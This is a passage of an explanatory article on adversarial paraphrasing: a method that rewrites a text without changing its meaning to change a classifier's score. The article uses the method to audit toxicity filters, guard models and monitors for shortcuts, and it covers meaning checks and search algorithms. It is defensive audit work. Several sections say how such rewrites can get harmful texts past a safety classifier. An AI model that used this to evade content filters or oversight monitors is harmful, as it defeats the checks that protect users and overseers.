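# Adversarial paraphrasing as a way to find what text classifiers respond to

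## What a paraphrase loop is and what it is for

Adversarial paraphrasing means rewording a text, without changing its meaning, to change the output of a program that classifies it. People can use it to get past a content filter, and those responsible for the filter can use it to find out what the filter responds to. If a comment loses the label "toxic" when a synonym replaces one word, the label depended on that word and not only on what the comment meant. A paraphrase loop systematically rewrites a text many times while keeping its meaning fixed, uses the classifier's score to select which rewrites to keep, and ends with a search for what those rewrites have in common.

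### How a text becomes a score and a label

A text classifier is a model that gives a text a score and, above a threshold, a label. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the text enters as a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ (how often each word occurs, for instance). Training sets a weight $w_i$ for each number and a constant $b$, and the model computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

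The result $p$ lies between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a text with $p = 0.74$ gets the label and a text with $p = 0.18$ does not. A large neural classifier works out its own features from the text, and nobody can simply read them off a list, but it also produces a number and compares it with a threshold.

The target property is what the score should measure. For example, Perspective API scores online comments for toxicity, which its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Guard models work the same way, screening a language model's prompts or answers for safety. The content filters and prompt-attack detection in Amazon's Bedrock service return one of six values from 0 to 1, according to AWS's *Score definitions*. Monitors are also classifiers, and check a language model's text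 or internal activity for unwanted behaviour such as deception.

In this invented example, a public library trains a classifier to flag abusive emails to its staff. The abusive training emails nearly always address the reader as "you", while the ordinary complaints mostly describe the sender's own account. The four new emails below have made-up scores, and the flagging threshold is 0.5.

| Email | Abusive? | Score |
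|---|---|---|
| You have charged me twice for one book. | no | 0.74 |
| My account shows two charges for one book. | no | 0.18 |
| You charged me twice because you are an idiot. | yes | 0.91 |
| My account shows two charges because the clerk is an idiot. | yes | 0.21 |

Abuse is the target property. The word "you" is a surface cue, meaning a feature of wording, layout or style that can change while the target property stays the same. If the classifier relies on "you" because the word was correlated with the label in the training data, the cue is also a shortcut. The polite complaint that scores 0.74 is a false positive, a text that the classifier flags even though it lacks the target property.

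Surface cues can be much more diffuse than a single pronoun. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sort them into particular words, styles, and concepts. Their example of a style cue is a set of beer reviews in which casual language goes with high ratings and formal language with low ones, so a model may mark a favourable review as negative because its language is formal. They planted a similar pairing in Yelp reviews and used them to train BERT, a small language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. Its accuracy was 61% on test reviews with the same pairing and 42% when they reversed it.

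Researchers use the word "shortcut" in different ways. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still found no unified formal definition in the field.

### Why high accuracy leaves the question open

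Developers normally test a classifier on texts set aside at random from the collection they trained it on. In the library's case, the test emails come from the same inbox as the training emails, and "you" goes with abuse in both sets, so a classifier that only looked for "you" would score well. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy network that distinguishes pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left of the image. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have solved the task, so testing on similar images can't show which one the network uses. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters controlled for that.

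Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can also follow different rules. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT a hundred times on the same data to predict whether one sentence follows from another. All hundred versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

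Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, puts the logic in two lines. Let $T$ be 1 when a text has the target property and 0 otherwise, let $N$ do the same for a cue, and compare

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

$s_2$ gives every text with the property a score of at least 1 and every text without it a score of at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore rank all the positives above all the negatives and get a perfect AUROC (the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative). Only $s_2$ changes when the cue changes and the property doesn't. Klein then measured this in probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The probes had to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', and gender matched profession nine times in ten in their training data. On one model, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate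 one. Swapping the gender of the person described moved their scores by between 9% and 42% of the gap between the two professions.

A stricter test holds out a whole source of texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Many of these were wholly malicious or wholly harmless, so a detector could predict the label from anything that identified the source. The AUROC was 0.996 under the usual random split and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. A drop like that is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which cue the detectors were using.

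### Two faults

A classifier can go wrong in two ways when a text changes, which Jia and Liang (2017) distinguished as oversensitivity and overstability in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. An oversensitive classifier changes its score although the meaning is the same, as when the score of the library's polite complaint falls from 0.74 to 0.18 after "you" is removed. An overstable classifier keeps about the same score although the meaning has changed, as when "my account shows two charges" scores about the same with or without an insult to the clerk. Jia and Liang tested sixteen question-answering systems for overstability by adding to each test paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The systems' average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) fell from 75% to 36%.

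Overstability has had less attention since, as *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) notes. That paper calls oversensitivity "fickleness" and overstability "obstinacy", and treats them as a trade-off. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that neither fault limits the other. For example, an evaluator that returns the same verdict for every text is unaffected by rewording but useless. They tested seven language models as judges of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. A paraphrase loop finds oversensitivity, so a classifier that passes may still be overstable. Detecting overstability requires edits that change the target property.

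The measured rate of oversensitivity depends on the classifier and the counting method. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports frequent label changes under meaning-preserving paraphrase, even in state-of-the-art guard models. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found very little oversensitivity in guards for AI agents. It tested typos, four rewriting styles and a human paraphrase, and no general-purpose guard changed its verdict more than 1.4 percentage points more often than in its own placebo condition. Two guards built specially for agents exceeded their placebo rates by 3.5 and 1.8 points. Subtracting the placebo rate gives lower figures than raw counts, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers. An auditor should not assume that there is a shortcut to find.

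### A shortcut in the data and a shortcut in the classifier

A shortcut in a dataset doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, but the two are easy to confuse, as happened in research on natural language inference. In that task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models that see only the hypothesis do far better than chance, which proves that the hypotheses leak the label. Many researchers concluded that models that see both sentences rely on this leak too.

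Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the inference. Their hypothesis-only model reached 70% accuracy on one dataset. They picked examples whose hypothesis was likely to leak the answer, then rewrote the premise by hand so that the right answer changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The full model got between 76% and 90% of the edited examples right for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the sixth, from "open" to "implied". Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by swapping in premises from unrelated examples. Over ten datasets, they found that some models do rely on the leak, depending on the task and the data.

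Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make the most direct comparison in *UNMASK*. They had a language model propose surface cues in an inference dataset and kept ten that were reliably associated with a label. A second model then rewrote examples to remove each cue, a short program checked that the cue was gone, and a third model checked that the meaning was unchanged. BERT used nine of the ten cues, while RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same examples, used six. The odds of a contradiction label were ten times higher when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", but neither classifier used this cue.

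Ravuru and Srivastava first checked whether each classifier over-predicted the label when the cue was present, but anything correlated with the cue can produce that excess. Only changing the cue while holding the rest of the input fixed can establish that the classifier uses it. Even such an edit never isolates the cue perfectly. When several cues occurred together, the researchers removed them together, so their figures are upper limits for any single cue.

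### The loop in five steps

1. Fix what must be preserved. For the library this means the same complaint, the same facts and the same degree of abuse or lack of it. The answer depends on the target property: as Chen and colleagues point out, evening out the register of a text is harmless if the classifier should judge how well evidence supports a claim, and fatal if it should judge tone.
2. Rewrite. A rewriter, which may be a model, a set of rules or a person, produces several versions of the text.
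3. Score. The auditor runs the classifier on the original and on every version.
4. Select. Versions that fail the check from step 1 go out. Of the rest, those that moved the score most become the starting points for another round. Search algorithms differ in how they pick them.
5. Analyse. The auditor compares the surviving rewrites with their originals, proposes a cue, and tests it on fresh texts.

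A common summary figure is the label flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one rewrite changes the label. This rate rises with the number of rewrites tried, so it needs to be interpreted carefully.

Selecting rewrites by score also has a built-in weakness, because it favours any change that moves the score, including off-target changes, meaning anything a rewrite alters besides the cue under test. For example, a version without "you" may also be shorter and more formal. The usual control is a placebo edit, which is the same kind and size as the real edit but leaves the suspected cue in place. If the placebo moves the score as much as the real edit, the cue doesn't explain the change in score. In Klein's experiments, replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by 1% to 6% of the gap between classes, which gives an idea of the background noise.

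### From back-translation to language models

Jia and Liang noted in 2017 that paraphrasing was the natural test for oversensitivity in text, but set it aside because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. A year later two groups had workable paraphrasers. One of them, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a requested grammatical form, in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. With ten forms per sentence, at least one paraphrase turned a correct prediction into a wrong one for 41.8% of the examples in a sentiment test. Human raters agreed that the original label still applied to 77.1% of a sample of these paraphrases, so nearly a quarter of the apparent failures were doubtful. This was not yet a loop, because the classifier's output played no part in choosing the paraphrases. The researchers left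 that step for future work.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, closed it. They produced paraphrases by translating sentences into other languages and back, and queried the classifier until its prediction changed. Writing $f$ for the classifier, they looked for an $x'$ such that

$$\mathrm{SemEq}(x, x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \neq f(x'),$$

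where $\mathrm{SemEq}$ is 1 if the two texts mean the same. They also condensed the rewrites into general replacement rules. One of them, "film" for "movie", overturned 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions.

Language models have since taken over the rewriting, and they can be asked to make one specific change. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to alter only the parts of a text that express a shortcut, so someone must already have identified the shortcut. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rewriter a description of a single feature and has it remove that feature. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate language model wrote the descriptions.

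### Removing a cue and adding one

An auditor can test a suspected cue by removing it from a text that has the target property or adding it to one that doesn't. For example, removing "you" from the insult to the library clerk lowers its score from 0.91 to 0.21. The auditor can also add the cue to the plain complaint about two charges and see whether its score rises above the threshold.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give the theory behind this. A word is necessary for a prediction to the extent that changing it changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that the prediction holds while everything else changes. For a perfect hate-speech classifier, "women" in "I hate women" would be highly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but hardly sufficient, since mentioning women is not hate speech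 either. To measure sufficiency, they kept the word and had a language model fill in new surroundings. They trained that model only on neutral text because it might otherwise have written something hateful around the word, making a correct flag look like an error. High sufficiency of identity terms was associated with wrongly flagging innocent mentions of a group, and low necessity with wrongly flagging abuse aimed at things like cauliflower.

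For someone auditing a safety classifier, the two directions differ mainly in the texts they produce. Removing cues from harmful texts produces a collection of harmful texts that the classifier misses, which anyone who obtains it can use to get past the classifier. Adding cues to harmless texts produces harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. Both change the cue while keeping the target property fixed, so adding cues gives the same kind of evidence that the classifier relies on them, with less risk of misuse. However, it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses harmful texts. A classifier might flag every polite email containing "you" and still catch insults without that word, because the insulting words are enough by themselves.

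## Deciding what a rewrite must preserve

The first step of the loop is to decide what every rewrite must preserve, so that a change in the classifier's score doesn't just reflect a change in the correct label.

### Same meaning, different label

The usual rule is that the rewrite must mean the same as the original. This normally keeps the correct label too, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that it doesn't always. If the task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, list similar meaning and an unchanged correct label as separate conditions, but in their automatic search they assume that similar meaning guarantees an unchanged label.

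That assumption is doubtful for toxicity, since rudeness is partly a matter of wording. *AraDetox* (2026), a collection of offensive Arabic texts with polite rewrites, turns "No, you are the dog, you pig" into "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner". The rewrite keeps the criticism but removes the abuse, which is what people who build such collections want. Under the annotation rules in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023), a rewrite can count as having the same content even if it changes "idiot" to "person", and annotators judge toxicity separately. An auditor who used this rule to test a toxicity filter would record a fault each time the filter correctly let a polite version through.

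The correct label for a detector of AI-written text depends on who produced the text, so a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still change the label. If a language model paraphrases a student's essay and the detector then flags it, the detector may well be right. To avoid this problem, the auditor can have a person do the rewriting or allow only formatting changes. The auditor can also decide in advance that human text polished by a machine still counts as human, which would make the flag a false positive.

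We should check whether a rewrite says the same thing as the original and whether the correct label still applies. Most of the available checks test only whether the meaning is the same.

### Edits that a program can verify

The strictest check is a program that accepts a rewrite only if it has exactly the same words in the same order as the original, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. This check misses changes in meaning that come from punctuation. For example, it would accept "The clerk said the manager is an idiot" as a rewrite of "The clerk, said the manager, is an idiot", even though the manager is now the one being called an idiot.

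The main drawback of this check is its limited coverage. It can test whether a classifier responds to capitals or line breaks, but not whether the library's classifier responds to "you". A looser version allows swaps from an approved list of synonyms, but a swap that preserves the meaning in one context may change it in another. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier's label changes. Morris and colleagues give an example in which it rewrote "Great character interaction" as "Gargantuan character interaction".

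### Mutual entailment

Entailment is the relation "implies" from natural language inference. Two texts pass this check if each entails the other:

$$\mathrm{Eq}(a,b) = \mathrm{Entail}(a \Rightarrow b) \wedge \mathrm{Entail}(b \Rightarrow a).$$

Requiring the original and the rewrite to each follow from the other catches lost and added information. A summary follows from the full text, for instance, but the full text doesn't follow from the summary.

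Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, took mutual entailment as their definition of a paraphrase. They paid online workers to write sentences that entailed a given sentence and followed from it, but looked as different from it as possible. A neural entailment model checked the first condition. For the second they used BLEURT, a learned similarity score that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1. With $m = 1$ if the entailment model accepted both directions and $m = 0$ otherwise, and $B$ for the BLEURT score, the payment in dollars was

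$$\text{reward} = \frac{m}{(1+e^{5B})^2},$$

with nothing for scores above 0.5. The workers made 5,007 attempts on 1,631 sentences. Of these attempts, 53% met both conditions, and the workers managed at least one success for 75% of the sentences. A language model that Nighojkar and Licato trained on the same reward succeeded in only 6% of its attempts on news sentences.

They then tested whether an ordinary paraphrase detector could recognise the workers' pairs. Its Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) was 0.36 on a standard test set and 0.22 on the new pairs, so it had apparently learned to rely on shared words. Adding the human and machine attempts to its training data raised its correlation on held-out human pairs from 0.22 to 0.53.

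The weak point is that a model, not a person, decided which pairs counted as equivalent. It accepted "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!" but rejected a rewrite that only added "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". BLEURT also made mistakes, such as scoring "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." at −0.87, so this near copy would earn about 97 cents under the formula. Because workers were paid based on these two models' outputs, their 53% success rate includes an unknown number of such errors.

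In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured how well an entailment model distinguishes faithful rewrites of instructions from rewrites that change the meaning. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of instructions and 0.53, close to chance, on a second set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 pairs and the uncertainty is wide (0.36 to 0.71), but an auditor shouldn't assume that an entailment model will work on a new kind of text. Even a perfect entailment model would miss changes in tone, because "he died" and "he croaked" entail each other.

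*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) used a language model to judge entailment in both directions, but this was too expensive to run on the thousands of candidates that some searches produce. Those searches filtered candidates by embedding similarity and applied the entailment check only to the final texts.

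### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. The standard comparison of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

and the check accepts a rewrite whose cosine is above a threshold. This is fast and catches rewrites that wander off the subject. Thresholds vary enormously. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which built a set of hate-speech texts with detoxified versions, counted 0.70 as the same meaning, while Morris and colleagues needed 0.98 before people agreed that the meaning was intact. The two used different encoders, so the numbers aren't on one scale, but this also means that nobody can copy a threshold from another project.

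The more basic problem is that cosine largely measures how much the wording changed. Changing one word may reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement may replace nearly all of its words. Frias audited a working "drift guard", which flagged a rewritten instruction as having changed in meaning when the cosine fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the broken rewrites scored between 0.83 and 0.9997 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. The guard did worst on weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities.

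Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found the same pattern in a widely used encoder, which gave "This movie is so good" a cosine of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to encoders learning to represent words by the contexts in which they occur, because opposites occur in similar contexts. The problem can be worse for long sentences. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two long, nearly identical sentences raised their cosine from 0.96 to 0.98.

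Rewrites can also change facts while staying close to the original by a similarity measure. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, used word vectors to keep rewrites of news stories close to the originals, and described the results as similar in meaning. One rewrite changed a 34–31 football victory to 21–22, and another changed a 15-month ban on cattle exports to a 20-year ban on beef imports. These changes might not matter when testing a topic classifier, but they would invalidate a test of a fake-news detector.

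Some encoders do better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. But when the drift guard used one of these two encoders, it did no better than chance on the second set of instructions, where faithful rewrites usually changed more words than reversals did. Embedding similarity takes little compute and is a reasonable first filter, but it is unsafe to rely on it alone.

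### A language model as judge

A language model can judge directly whether two texts mean the same thing, and it seems to do so very well on ordinary paraphrases. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human experts on 94% of judgements and found only five failures in 2,400 rewrites. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined a smaller GPT model with a two-way entailment filter and had people check about 1,250 of the accepted pairs. They agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

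Unlike a paraphrase loop, neither project selected its paraphrases by a classifier's score. Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 rewrites, 50 of which are bad because they change the correct label, and the judge rejects 40 of those 50 and nothing else. Only 10 of the 960 accepted rewrites are bad, about 1%. Suppose also that the classifier's label changes for 2% of the sound rewrites (19 of 950) and 80% of the bad ones (8 of 10), since a good classifier should change its label when the correct label changes. The loop keeps only the rewrites that change the classifier's label, so it keeps 27, of which 8, or about 30%, are bad. This share is larger for a better classifier, because sound rewrites change its label less often.

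Measurements are much worse on texts produced by search. *LBA* (2026) had GPT-4o classify texts that several search methods had produced to fool BERT, and its measure of label consistency was as low as 61% for one method. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined a related task, judging whether an attack on a language model had succeeded. Using 6,442 human-verified labels, it found that judges performed near chance under the conditions of adversarial testing.

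A judge may also make the same mistakes as the classifier. As its title indicates, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that sets of sentence pairs differing in one point of grammar become easier for language models when a model replaces the human check. If something similar happens with paraphrases, the judge will tend to reject the pairs that would have exposed a fault in the classifier.

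### Human review

All the other checks are measured against human judgments, but those depend on the question people are asked. *Is BERT Really Robust?* asked two judges per text whether a rewrite was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to its source. Morris and colleagues objected that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. They instead asked ten people per pair to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", and required an average of 4. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, and those of a second program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

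They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people did agree, and added a grammar checker. The share of texts whose label the program could change fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, from 85.0% to 13.9% on long ones, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The grammar checker accounted for little of the drop, since removing it raised the share by about one point at most on these three sets. Removing the threshold for word similarity raised the share to 74.6% on Yelp.

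The lost rewrites were not necessarily all bad. Herel and colleagues had five people rate 100 successful rewrites from the original, loose TextFooler in each of four datasets. They then recalculated the success rate, counting only the rewrites that the raters accepted.

| Texts | Label changed | Label changed and people accepted the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% |
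| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the apparent successes on the offensive tweets failed human review, leaving acceptable rewrites that changed the label for 20.4% of the tweets. When Herel and colleagues ran the tightened program with the same encoder, it changed the label for only 1.0% of the tweets. Part of the gap arises because the human review used a more lenient threshold (an average of 2.5 on a four-point scale). Even so, a threshold strict enough to keep out bad rewrites probably discards many good ones, and an auditor who relied on it would underestimate the classifier's faults.

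In the largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people labelled reviews that nine word-swapping programs had altered. They gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for roughly 17 percentage points. People correctly labelled 55% of the texts from the worst two programs and 87.5% of those from the best. One program's rewrites averaged only 2.09 out of 4 for preserved meaning, yet people labelled 87% of them correctly. A reviewer who judges only whether the meaning is preserved can therefore reject rewrites that are good evidence about a sentiment classifier.

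Human review is slow, and reviewers disagree. In the study by Morris and colleagues, typically only about half of the ten judges chose the most common of the five answers.

Reviewers should also mark broken grammar as an off-target change. Half of TextFooler's rewrites contained more grammatical errors than their originals. Asking whether a text looks machine-altered is less useful for an audit, because genuine text can look altered too. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024), five out of ten judges thought a computer had altered a genuine sentence from a film review.

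### One pair through every check

The library from the earlier example receives this email: "The clerk is useless. I want my money back." The loop rewrites it as "The clerk was no help. I want a refund." The score drops from 0.66 to 0.29, below the threshold of 0.5. The pair and all the results below are invented.

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in the same order | several words differ | reject |
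| Mutual entailment | "useless" implies "no help", but not the reverse | reject |
| Embedding similarity | cosine of 0.91 | accept at 0.70, reject at 0.98 |
| Language-model judge | "same meaning" | accept |
| Ten people, asked about meaning | average of 4.1 out of 5 | accept |
| Ten people, asked whether each email is abusive | 6 say yes to the original, 2 to the rewrite | reject |

The disagreement between the last two rows matters most. Both emails make the same complaint, but the original expresses contempt for a person and the rewrite describes a bad visit. If the library counts contempt for its staff as abuse, the classifier was right to give the rewrite a lower score, and the pair reveals no fault. If it counts only threats and slurs, neither email is abusive, the original is a false positive, and the pair is useful evidence about the wording that triggered it. The library has to choose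 a definition itself, because no check can settle the question, and give it to reviewers in writing before they see any rewrites.

### Reporting the rewrites that fail

Selection raises the share of bad rewrites, so the auditor should draw the review sample at the end, from kept rewrites that changed the label and passed every automatic check. Reviewers should not see the scores. The auditor should also give them some unaltered texts to measure how often they mislabel those.

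The correction follows the recalculated success rate of Herel and colleagues. Let $F$ be the label flip rate and $q$ the share of reviewed rewrites that fail, with one rewrite reviewed for each sampled text. The verified flip rate is

$$F_{\text{verified}} = F\,(1-q).$$

Suppose the loop changes the label of 120 out of 400 emails, so $F = 30\%$. Reviewers look at one rewrite for each of 60 emails, drawn at random from the 120, and reject 15, so $q = 25\%$ and the verified rate is 22.5%. The 95% confidence interval for $q$ runs from about 16% to 37%, which puts the verified rate between 19% and 25%. The auditor should report this range next to the raw 30%. The verified rate may be too low, because an email whose reviewed rewrite was rejected may have another that would have passed. If reviewers had rejected none of the 60, $q$ could still be as high as about 5%.

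Borderline pairs like the one about the useless clerk should be reported separately. The simplest way to handle them is to calculate the verified rate twice, once counting them as failures and once as passes, and to claim only what holds both times. The same goes for any cue the auditor proposes. If "you" seems to explain the score changes across all the kept rewrites, but not across the ones reviewers accepted, it may only be a sign that the rewriter was removing the abuse.

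## Running the search for rewrites that change the score

Once the meaning check is in place, the auditor can search for the rewrites that pass it and change the score most. Most search methods come from research on classifiers of film reviews, news and questions, where a wrong label does little harm. The examples here come from the same tasks.

### The objective

Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's score for a text $x$, and let $M(x,x')$ be 1 if the rewrite $x'$ passes the meaning check and 0 otherwise. The search looks for the $x'$ with the highest value of

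$$J(x') = d\,\bigl[s(x')-s(x)\bigr] - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x')}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}-1\right) \quad \text{subject to } M(x,x')=1 .$$

The sign $d$ is 1 if the auditor wants to raise the score and −1 to lower it. PPL is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right],$$

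where $l$ is the number of words. Clumsy or ungrammatical text usually has high perplexity, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts against a rewrite.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment classifier gives "The plot drags, but the cast is wonderful" a positive score of 0.62, and the auditor wants to lower it with $\lambda = 0.1$. Changing "plot" to "story" lowers the score to 0.48 and raises the perplexity from 40 to 44, so $J = 0.14 - 0.01 = 0.13$. "Drags the plot, wonderful but the cast is" lowers the score to 0.30, but its perplexity is 200, so $J = 0.32 - 0.40 = -0.08$ and the search keeps "story".

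Meaning is a condition in this formula, not one more term in the sum, and that choice matters. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a paraphraser with the reward

$$r = 0.5\,(1-p) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label and MI averages an entailment model's scores in the two directions. A faithful rewrite with MI = 1 that lowers $p$ to 0.7 earns 0.65. An unfaithful one with MI = 0.4 that lowers $p$ to 0 earns 0.70, so the paraphraser can profit by changing the meaning. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, closed this gap with

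$$r = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta V)\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label and $\delta$ is 0 if the rewrite fails any check. The cap of 10 means that every drop above about 0.29 earns the same, so this reward doesn't separate a strong cue from a moderate one.

### An audit that logs every candidate

The pseudocode below runs the search twice on each text. In the directed run, the rewriter receives the scores of earlier rewrites. In the undirected run, it paraphrases without them.

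```
for each text x in the search set:
    for run in (directed, undirected):
        current = x
        for round = 1 to T:
            for k = 1 to K:
                y = rewrite(current, run)
                log x, current, y, run, round,
                    score, perplexity, result of the meaning check against x
            best = the y from this round that passes the check
                   and has the highest J
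            if best exists and J(best) > J(current):
                current = best
```

The meaning check always compares a rewrite with the original text, because ten small changes that are each acceptable can add up to a different meaning.

Search programs usually save only the successful rewrites, which is enough to show that a classifier can fail. An auditor looking for a cue also needs the failures. Suppose the score fell in 28 rewrites that replaced "plot". The word is a likely cue if only 30 rewrites replaced it, but not if 300 did, and the auditor can't tell which from the successes alone. Saving the rejected rewrites also lets the auditor tighten or loosen the meaning check later and recount, although a different check might have led the search to try different rewrites.

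### Sampling and keeping the best

The simplest search generates $k$ independent rewrites of each text and keeps the one with the highest $J$. Roth and colleagues used a version of this as their baseline, randomly sampling 48 rewrites per text from an ordinary paraphraser. At least one acceptable rewrite changed the label for 30.6% of film reviews and 20.8% of financial news snippets. When they used the paraphraser's most probable outputs instead, the figures fell to 14.5% and 11.3%, probably because those outputs resemble each other.

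This method needs no training, and all the rewrites can run in parallel. It tends to find cues that any paraphrase is likely to disturb, such as common words with an obvious synonym, and to miss cues that the paraphraser rarely touches or that matter only when two or three changes occur together. On a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, only 1.9 of the 48 rewrites changed the label on average, so an auditor who sampled five or ten would have missed many of the rewrites that did.

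### Rewrite and rollback

Xu and colleagues designed R&R to find combinations of changes. The program picks three consecutive words at random, and BERT proposes two, three or four words to replace them. R&R then calculates a combined score $C$ for fluency, similarity and closeness to a wrong label. If $C$ rises, the program keeps the change. If $C$ falls, it still keeps the change with probability

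$$\alpha = \exp\bigl[C(\text{new}) - C(\text{old})\bigr].$$

The program therefore keeps a change that lowers $C$ by 0.7 about half the time. Doubling the original text's perplexity lowers $C$ by 5 points, so the program keeps a change with no other effect less than 1% of the time. Accepting some changes that lower $C$ helps because a change that does nothing alone may work together with a later one. When Xu and colleagues made the program accept only improvements, it changed fewer labels, which they attribute to the search getting stuck.

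Every ten steps, the program also tries undoing each edit in the texts that the classifier now mislabels, and restores the original wording if the label stays wrong. This step is the most useful for an audit because the remaining edits are close to the ones needed to change the label. In one review, the only remaining edit changed "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list", and the label went from negative to positive although the review still called the film "pure junk". In a news story, "private lab" became "bio testing company" and the topic changed from technology to business, which suggests that the classifier associates "company" with business.

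R&R took 15.8 seconds per film review on one graphics processor, while TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, took 0.45 seconds. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, R&R changed the label for 63.4% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and TextFooler did so for 26.0%. Because R&R makes small edits and undoes the unnecessary ones, it is good at finding cues in single words and short phrases. Changing a cue spread over the whole text, such as a formal tone, would require many edits at once, which the similarity threshold makes unlikely.

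### Training the rewriter

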